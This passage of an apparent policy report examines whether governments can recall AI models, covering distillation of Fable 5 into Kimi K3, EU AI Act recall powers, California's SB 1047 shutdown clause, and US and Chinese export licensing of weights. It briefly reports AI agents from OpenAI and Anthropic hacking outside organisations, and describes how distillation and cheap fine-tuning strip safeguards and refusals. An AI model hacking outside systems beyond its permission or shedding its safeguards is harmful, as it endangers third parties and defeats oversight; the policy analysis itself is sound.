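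None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry did respond, urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry had rejected the claims about Kimi K3 that summer. It added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

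In July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, had already said that K3's gains came from original design and not from distilling an existing model (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that another employee, Randy Xia, joked that Moonshot must have set a world record, since Fable 5 came out on 1 July and K3 followed 15 days later. Xia left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was public before the shutdown, but even with those days included, Moonshot could hardly have built K3 from scratch in the time available. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some researchers saw no evidence for the American claim.

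Both sides could be partly right. Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), then improve it with a much smaller amount of carefully chosen material. Huang spoke of training on 20 trillion tokens. The agencies put the distilled material at billions of tokens, and even 20 billion would be a thousandth of Huang's figure. Moonshot may well have designed K3 and done most of its training independently, but still used Fable 5's replies in the final stage, where a few weeks and a small amount of good data can make a large difference.

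### Why a host can't recall an imitation

Anthropic's June shutdown of Fable 5 stopped people from collecting more of its replies, but they could still train on those they had already saved. The American government could have shut down Fable 5 permanently without removing any of K3's abilities.

It helps that the maker of an imitation, unlike the holder of a stolen copy, is often a known company that can be located. But that company owns its model's weights and may be in a country whose government doesn't want to recall them. If the company publishes the weights, as Moonshot did, even its own government can't recall them. Investigators would also struggle to prove where the model's abilities came from. Some techniques can trace a derivative to its base model by comparing weights, but a distilled model's weights can be entirely different from its teacher's.

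Distillation may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers were separate systems on Anthropic's machines, so a company that trains a model on Fable 5's replies does not get them. The company can also discard any refusals before training. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections, and Kratsios made a similar point in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An authority that approved a hosted model because of its safeguards may therefore face a distilled model that has some of the same abilities but lacks those safeguards.

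A licence can require the host to make distillation harder. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with implausibly heavy use, and patterns that appear only when companies compare their records. They also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer caught by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. The regulator would also have approved the model based on tests of replies that differ from those some users receive. A host that limits or closes a suspicious account avoids both problems, but it also alerts the distiller, who may then try another route.

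## The EU power to recall a model and California's shutdown clause

Microsoft and Runway voluntarily withdrew WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, respectively. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose AI model under the European Union's AI Act. The EU's legislators didn't specify what a recall means for copies the developer no longer holds. California's legislature passed a related bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, and critics attacked this clause from both sides.

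### Withdrawal and recall in the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI much as EU law regulates toys and machinery. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes it as "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Withdrawal and recall also come from product law. If a toy turns out to be dangerous, its maker withdraws it by stopping shops from selling it, and recalls it by getting it back from families who have bought it.

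Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines withdrawal of an AI system as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain off the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and covers any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

Both definitions depend on a measure's aim rather than its result. A company that asks every known customer to delete a model has carried out a recall in the legal sense, even if half of them ignore the request and keep using it.

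The Commission's original proposal, which Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* reproduces, defined recall only as return to the provider. That works for a toy, which the family no longer has after posting it back, but a company that sends back a file of model weights still has the file. The final text also covers taking a system out of service and disabling it. This suits software better, although somebody with access to each copy still has to carry it out.

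The definition of a deployer also leaves out many private users. It covers a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority but excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who runs a model at home is not a deployer.

Finally, Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, while the Commission's power is to recall the models inside them. A court would probably apply the definition to models too, but the legislators left the two definitions unchanged in their 2026 amendments.

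### The Commission's power over models

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, through its AI Office. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Giving a model away counts as making it available on the market if the provider does so in the course of a commercial activity.

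The AI Office would normally evaluate a model before a recall. Article 92 allows an evaluation if the provider's documents don't show whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the model is open-weight, the evaluators can download the weights.

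Strictly, only a request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may request a recall wherever it is "necessary and appropriate", so in an emergency it could perhaps request one before finishing an evaluation. A provider that challenged the request in court would certainly ask for the evidence.

The AI Office may also negotiate before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Such an offer is less useful for an open-weight model, because it would apply only to the provider's future versions.

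Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A fine that large gives a provider a strong reason to do whatever it can, but doesn't give it access to copies on other people's computers.

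### Open-source models and people who modify them

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies that use open models, explains that the Act exempts providers of open-source models from supplying certain technical documentation and information for businesses that build on the model. Providers must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material, which nobody can work out from the weights.

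The exemption doesn't cover every model that people call "open". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit commercial use or require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence has such a condition, so K3 probably doesn't qualify.

A model with systemic risk gets no open-source exemption. An open licence does not reduce a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the Act's preamble, early contact with the regulator also has a practical benefit, because the measures that the Act requires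 may be harder to take after an open release. EU legislators evidently understood the problem of recalling open models, even though they gave the Commission the same power over open and hosted ones.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. Under the 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. An H100 processor performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold would take

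10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million processor-hours

Reaching the threshold costs about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Toh and Jain cite experiments that removed a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. Someone who did the same and published the result would be tens of thousands of times below the threshold. The rule therefore covers companies that have done enough training to create something like a new model, but not the cheap changes that can make an existing one more dangerous.

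Separate rules apply to AI systems. A company that builds a modified model into a product may become the provider of that product, even if it has done too little training to become the provider of the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

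The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the questions were about how developers stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing their models (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The Commission also asked how developers monitor use after release, which a provider of open weights can answer only in part.

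On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside computer systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

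By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. By early December the Commission had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall.

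This restraint is partly policy. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where they fail. The incidents were also an awkward first test of those powers, because some involved models that were still in testing. A model that has never been on the market can't be withdrawn from it, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Commission maintains that a provider's duties begin with the main training run, but Gori told Soares that lawyers disagree about how its powers apply to an unreleased model.

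Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has already shut down the model and now uses a different one. Hosts replace their models every few months, so a slow procedure could end with an order to recall a model that nobody offers any more. Old open-weight models stay in use much longer, but a recall order can achieve much less against them.

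### A dangerous model, six months after release

Suppose that a company in Lyon publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk in January 2027. It has carried out the required tests and found no serious danger. In July, researchers show that a few days of further training turn the model into a competent guide to making a dangerous virus. By then people have downloaded it two million times. The Commission might proceed as follows:

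1. The scientific panel sends an alert, and the AI Office downloads the model and confirms the result.
2. The AI Office opens talks with the company, which offers to publish a safer version. The Commission decides that this isn't enough, because nobody has to switch to the new version.
3. The Commission requests a recall under Article 93. The request goes to the company in Lyon, because the article applies only to providers.
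4. The company deletes its download pages, switches off its own hosted service, tells its cloud partners to do the same and asks every customer it knows to delete the model.

The company has now obeyed, and fining it would achieve nothing further because it cannot disable the remaining copies. What happens to those copies depends on who has them.

| Copy | Effect of the Commission's request | Other ways to stop it |
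|---|---|---|
| The company's hosted service and download pages | The company shuts them down | None needed |
| A mirror on another download site | None, unless the site agrees to remove it | Possibly a notice under EU rules for online platforms |
| A copy inside a European company's product | None, unless that company cooperates | An order from a national authority against the product |
| A lightly modified derivative | None, because its maker isn't a provider | The same as for an unmodified copy |
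| A heavily retrained derivative | None, until its maker gets a separate request | The same as for an unmodified copy |
| A private copy at home | None | Criminal law, if the owner misuses it |
| A copy outside the EU | None, unless its holder cooperates | The law of that country |

A mirror is hard to fit into the Act. Article 3 defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available on the market, but a mirror may hold only a model, and the volunteer who uploaded it may not be engaged in commercial activity. The Commission could try the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content, but it would first have to show that weights that were lawful in June had become illegal content in July. A large site would probably remove the weights anyway if the company and the Commission both asked, as Hugging Face and GitHub have often done for companies.

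National authorities have more power over businesses. They can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that endangers health or safety, including one built on the Lyon model. But they would have to find the affected products and deal with them one at a time, across 27 countries. Companies that deploy a model have reason to cooperate, as the debate over Kimi K3 showed. Such orders could therefore remove the Lyon model from much of European commerce within months, but they wouldn't affect someone who kept a copy to make a virus.

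If the company were in Beijing instead of Lyon, its representative in the EU would receive the request. The Commission's leverage would depend on how much European business the company had to lose. Even if the company complied, users in other countries could lawfully keep their copies, and anyone in the EU could download one from a site abroad.

If a thief took the weights of a hosted model, the provider would never have supplied that copy to the market, so it would have nothing to withdraw. Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A court would then have to decide whether the company's unwillingness is enough, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the theft.

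For published weights, then, a recall amounts to withdrawing the model and issuing a warning. The provider stops supplying the model, and the official finding of danger gives businesses a strong reason to drop it. That would probably achieve more than Runway's quiet removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which left commercial hosts free to keep offering it. But the Commission would be mistaken to accept weaker evidence before a release just because it can recall the model later.

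The Act doesn't require a provider to get permission before publishing a model with systemic risk, though the provider must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. It has no equivalent of the licence amendment that the Yucca Mountain rules generally require before an irreversible step. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code recognises that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards beforehand. The signatories of November's open letter objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Such checks are most valuable in the weeks before a developer publishes its weights, when the Commission can still prevent the release.

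### California's shutdown clause

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the final text, this meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

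Anthropic could have met this duty with Fable 5, as the model's shutdown in June 2026 showed. Moonshot could have met it with Kimi K3 until it published the weights, after which it could have shut down only its own copies. The duty would not have covered stolen copies or copies that other people had downloaded to their own servers.

Open-source developers had feared a much stricter rule. An early version of the bill defined full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody or control of "a person", without specifying that this person was the developer. Read broadly, it would have required developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. Nobody can do that with ordinary weights, so the clause would have effectively banned publishing large models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had the clause amended to refer to the developer's control.

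Objections continued after the amendment. In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if somebody could shut them down at any time. Under the final wording, anyone who had downloaded a copy had no reason to fear this. The fear was reasonable for customers who ran a derivative on the developer's own machines, though they face the same risk with any hosted service.

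People who worried more about catastrophic misuse had the opposite complaint, that the clause exempted copies nobody can monitor or correct while requiring a shutdown switch for hosted models, where monitoring and correction are easiest. A developer could avoid most of the duty by publishing the weights and closing its own service.

Both complaints focus too much on the shutdown clause. No wording could have given developers control over downloaded copies, so the clause had to exempt them. The bill dealt with those copies elsewhere, by forbidding a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. This constrained open release much more than the shutdown clause did, because a derivative remained the original developer's concern unless somebody had spent at least $10 million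 retraining it. The EU's guidelines don't treat someone who makes a cheap modification as a new provider, whereas under SB 1047 the original developer would have had to consider such modifications before releasing the model.

The developer would have made that judgement itself, without needing an agency's approval. The state's attorney general could have sued if the developer acted unlawfully, but a lawsuit after the release couldn't have brought the weights back.

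Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, instead requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut down a model, even one they host.

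## Export rules that license the transfer of weights

The EU's AI Act lets a developer publish a model without asking permission first, but export law can require a licence before anything leaves the country. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, a hosted model. China's draft rules of October 2026 and a US rule of January 2025 instead require a licence to transfer weights and don't restrict hosted use. They differ on whether a developer needs a licence to publish weights.

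### China's October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. A company needs a licence to export a restricted technology, which normally takes two steps. The authorities first allow the company to negotiate with a foreign buyer, then review the signed contract.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

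The prohibited AI items include technology for generating and altering malicious code. They also include models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security, as 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports.

Most leading models would fall into the restricted group, if any. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

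- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so the third test covers an efficient model that the second does not. But a model's legal status then depends on what competitors release. A smaller model that ranks ninth in March might need a licence then but not by June, even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

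Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the ministry spokesperson's explanation of how the rules would apply abroad. They apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface receives no technology, so the developer needs no licence. The developer does need one to install the model on servers abroad. If the servers belong to its own overseas cloud, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable.

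The rules are mostly lenient where the developer keeps the weights and stricter where someone else gets them. One exception is "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices, which can give users working weights. The ministry leaves this out too, presumably because it has small models in mind.

### Registration before export

The catalogue is still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. They must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The rule also covers exports that were under way on that date. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to the Ministry of Commerce (商务部), the main items on the form are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Test results are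 not among these items.

Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. Both companies had then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. Its notice covered some recently released models and others that it still expected to release, 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026) reports.

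The registrations show that Chinese developers treat publishing weights as an export they should report, but not that anyone examined whether the models were safe to publish. Registration suits sales better than publication, since a company can name the buyer of a licence but not everyone who will download a file.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries had issued no final catalogue when EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) appeared on 22 October, and registration continues until a final version takes effect. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about seven weeks before the draft, although the headline suggests the two happened together. The model would stay outside the catalogue because the ministries exclude technology that is already public.

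GLM-5.3 is still a useful test of the draft. Anthropic recorded complete exploits in 50 of the model's 410 attempts on a hacking benchmark, compared with 56 of 410 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. If Z.ai wanted to publish a similar model under the new catalogue, the outcome would depend largely on how officials classified it. If they decided that a general-purpose model with this ability counts as technology for generating malicious code, Z.ai could not export it at all. If they treated it as an ordinary restricted model, Z.ai could get an automatic licence to publish it. The draft doesn't mention GLM-5.3 or any similar case.

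### The American rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added entry 4E091 to the US export control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

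Published weights were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. American export rules also generally do not cover published information. The exemption made little difference that January, because the best-known large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold.

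The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to divert weaker weights when they could download stronger ones. This is sensible for each model separately, but it meant that one company could end the controls on several competitors' models by publishing a stronger one.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody knows how well the licensing would have worked.

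Critics called the exemption for published weights a loophole. Under 4E091, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil that had promised to guard them, but it could have posted the same file publicly without one. The rule controlled transfers that a government had some chance of reversing but exempted public release, which a government could never reverse.

The bureau's position was reasonable, since it wanted to keep foreign rivals from getting secret weights. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret model is unlikely to publish it just to avoid applying for a licence. But companies publish models for other reasons, such as attracting developers or weakening a competitor's business. An exemption for weights that are already public makes sense, since requiring a licence can't make them secret again. That reason doesn't apply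 to first publication, which the government can still prevent.

China's draft export rules leave out weights that are already public but cover future releases. However, 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that these releases can receive an automatic licence.

| What the developer does with a covered model | China's 2026 draft | US item 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it online | No licence | No licence |
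| Installs it on its own servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic | Licence, with exceptions for US and allied companies |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Licence | Licence, with exceptions for allied customers |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which can be automatic | No licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |

### A permit that can be used only once

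A licence to transfer weights rightly puts the government's decision before the irreversible step, as the Yucca Mountain rules do for nuclear waste. But unlike revoking a permit to run a waste site, revoking a permit to publish weights has no practical effect once the developer has published them.

Suppose that two developers jointly own a model, and in January China's commerce ministry licenses each of them to transfer it. One developer installs it for a telephone company in Jakarta, and the other publishes the weights. In March, researchers find that the model gives dangerous help with viruses. The ministry can order the first developer to stop supporting the Jakarta copy and demand its deletion. The telephone company may refuse, but it is a known holder with a business to protect, and it probably wants future updates. The second developer can take down its download page, but that doesn't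 remove the copies people already have.

A government should therefore demand more evidence as it loses the power to recall a model. In the illustrative calculation, the acceptable chance that a model was harmful was about 14% for a securely hosted model, 8.5% if a copy might have escaped (roughly the case for a foreign customer whose security is uncertain) and 3.2% for a published model. China's draft is stricter for models on a customer's servers than for online access, but then becomes more lenient for published models, where the calculation supports the most caution.

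The ministry says an automatic licence lets technology leave almost as soon as the exporter reports it, so the government at least learns that a powerful model is about to become public. Under China's Foreign Trade Law, in National Law Review's translation, automatic licences exist to monitor trade in goods that companies may freely export. If officials used the same approach for weights, they would have a record of irreversible exports but would not have decided whether to allow any of them.

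Beijing has considered stricter controls. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged support for open source in a speech in Shanghai, though he also called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Chinese developers have won many foreign users by publishing weights, so a ban would hurt them. The October draft gives far more weight to that commercial interest than to the risk of misuse.

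The government could keep most of the benefit by making licences automatic only for models that pass a test for dangerous abilities with their safeguards removed. *Beyond the Binary* proposes this kind of link between openness and demonstrated safety. The developer of a model that fails would have to wait while officials reviewed the results and warned likely targets. These conditions must apply before publication because the developer can't monitor other people's copies afterwards.

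CNAS warns that nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, so some models will pass when they shouldn't. This uncertainty is a good reason to set the limit for publication lower than the best available test alone would justify, but officials will also sometimes refuse a harmless model.

### A developer who moves abroad

A Chinese developer that trains a model in China could not legally avoid the licence by publishing the weights from an office in Singapore. Sending the weights to that office is an export, so the developer would need a licence for the transfer, whatever it did with them afterwards. The ministry might not notice the transfer, since the file would look like other encrypted company traffic, but if it did, it could punish the developer's staff and seize its assets in China.

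If the developer trains the model in Singapore, the weights are never in China and so are never exported from it. The developer may still have taken restricted training methods abroad, but methods in an engineer's head are harder to trace than a file. The draft would make moving training abroad easier, since it offers automatic licences for Chinese companies' own computing centres overseas and for joint research that uses foreign resources. By contrast, the American chip rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' computing abroad, which may keep more of their training in China, where Beijing can control the resulting models.

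Beijing has shown that it can pursue a company that leaves China. Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks of the news, and in April 2026 they prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal, according to 荣.

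Undoing the sale took eight months, but it was possible because officials knew the buyer, the seller and the price, and the shares could be returned. If a company in Singapore publishes a model's weights, nobody can comply with an order eight months later to return them. The threat of punishment might still deter the company from publishing them, especially if its founders have families or investments in China.

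The United States could cover some foreign developers under 4E091, which extended to weights that companies abroad had trained on advanced American-designed chips. But these weights were also exempt if published. Without that exemption, Washington could have required a developer in Abu Dhabi to get a licence and threatened to cut off its chip supply if it published without one. The threat would have had little effect on a developer that already had enough chips or used Chinese ones.

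Neither government's licence binds developers outside its jurisdiction, as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 showed. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They could use the dialogue to agree on which models need a review before publication, but they would need tests that each trusted the other to apply.

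### Are weights speech?

An American rule that required permission to publish weights could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway.

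The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software and counted posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected expression. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

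That ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the appeals court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence to put the code online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid, and acknowledged that national security could outweigh the programmer's interest.

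Neither case settles the status of weights. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and a person can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. This makes them similar to a compiled program, which a computer can run but few people can read, and the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on that kind of code. But researchers publish weights alongside papers so that others can check and extend their work, and some study the numbers directly to learn how a model works. A court could find that sharing weights is expression for these people even if most users only want to run the model.

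Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a model that helps people build weapons. The argument would be much weaker if officials refused a licence because they disliked the political views expressed in the model's output.

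The Supreme Court set out safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The Court has since allowed looser procedures for permits that don't depend on a speaker's message, such as those for events in a public park, as long as officials follow clear standards and courts can review their decisions.

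A licence for weights could meet the stricter standard. Congress would define the dangerous abilities in the statute, so an agency could not refuse a model for other reasons. The agency might have 30 days to test the model and either approve it or ask a judge to block publication. The judge would need to see classified evidence about biological weapons, and the developer's lawyers would need enough access to challenge it.

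Free-speech law and staged approval conflict when the agency misses its deadline. If officials could delay forever, they could suppress a model without justifying the decision, so a speech lawyer would let the developer publish on day 31. But that release would be permanent, even if the agency found a serious danger on day 32. As a compromise, the agency could ask a judge for one short extension if it had evidence of a specific danger, while the developer kept the model hosted. The public could use the model during the dispute, but researchers who need the weights would have to wait.

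American courts have occasionally accepted such a restraint. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information.

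## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: gathering the evidence before an open release

A developer can use a permit to publish weights only once, so an authority has to gather its evidence beforehand. OpenAI has tried two ways of gathering evidence about its own models. In 2019 it published four versions of its language model GPT-2, smallest first, and studied the effects of each before publishing the next. In 2025 it trained the most dangerous versions it could of a new model, gpt-oss, and published the original after those versions fell short of its risk threshold.

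### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, and in February 2019 its paragraphs were unusually realistic. OpenAI feared that people would use it to generate fake news, so it first released only the smallest version (Synced, 2019). According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

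| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI couldn't recall any version of GPT-2 once it was released, but it could still withhold the larger ones. In August, it planned to release the full model within a few months, and said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change that plan. It didn't say how much misuse would be enough to change it.

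Four research groups studied the full model privately while OpenAI was still withholding it. One of them, at Cornell University, produced the credibility scores by surveying people about text from different versions. The score rose by 0.65 between the second and third versions and by 0.19 between the third and fourth. OpenAI considered the last increase low, which made it more inclined to publish. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and concluded that extremists could do the same.

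OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, it had estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The difference matters because people write most text. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of the 10,000 articles on a website, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both GPT-2's articles and human ones. It would correctly flag 95 articles by GPT-2 and wrongly flag 495 by people.

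These private studies couldn't show what the public would do with the full model, so OpenAI had to rely on evidence from the smaller versions already in use. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat, and it had no way to observe downloaded copies.

Even if nobody had misused the smaller versions, that would be weak evidence about the full model unless misuse grows gradually with size. A propagandist may ignore a model until its text is good enough to save work, so there might be no misuse of any version below that level, even the one closest to it. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

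### Others rebuilt the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University then rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter version and published the weights before OpenAI did. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release for security works only if the model is hard for others to replicate.

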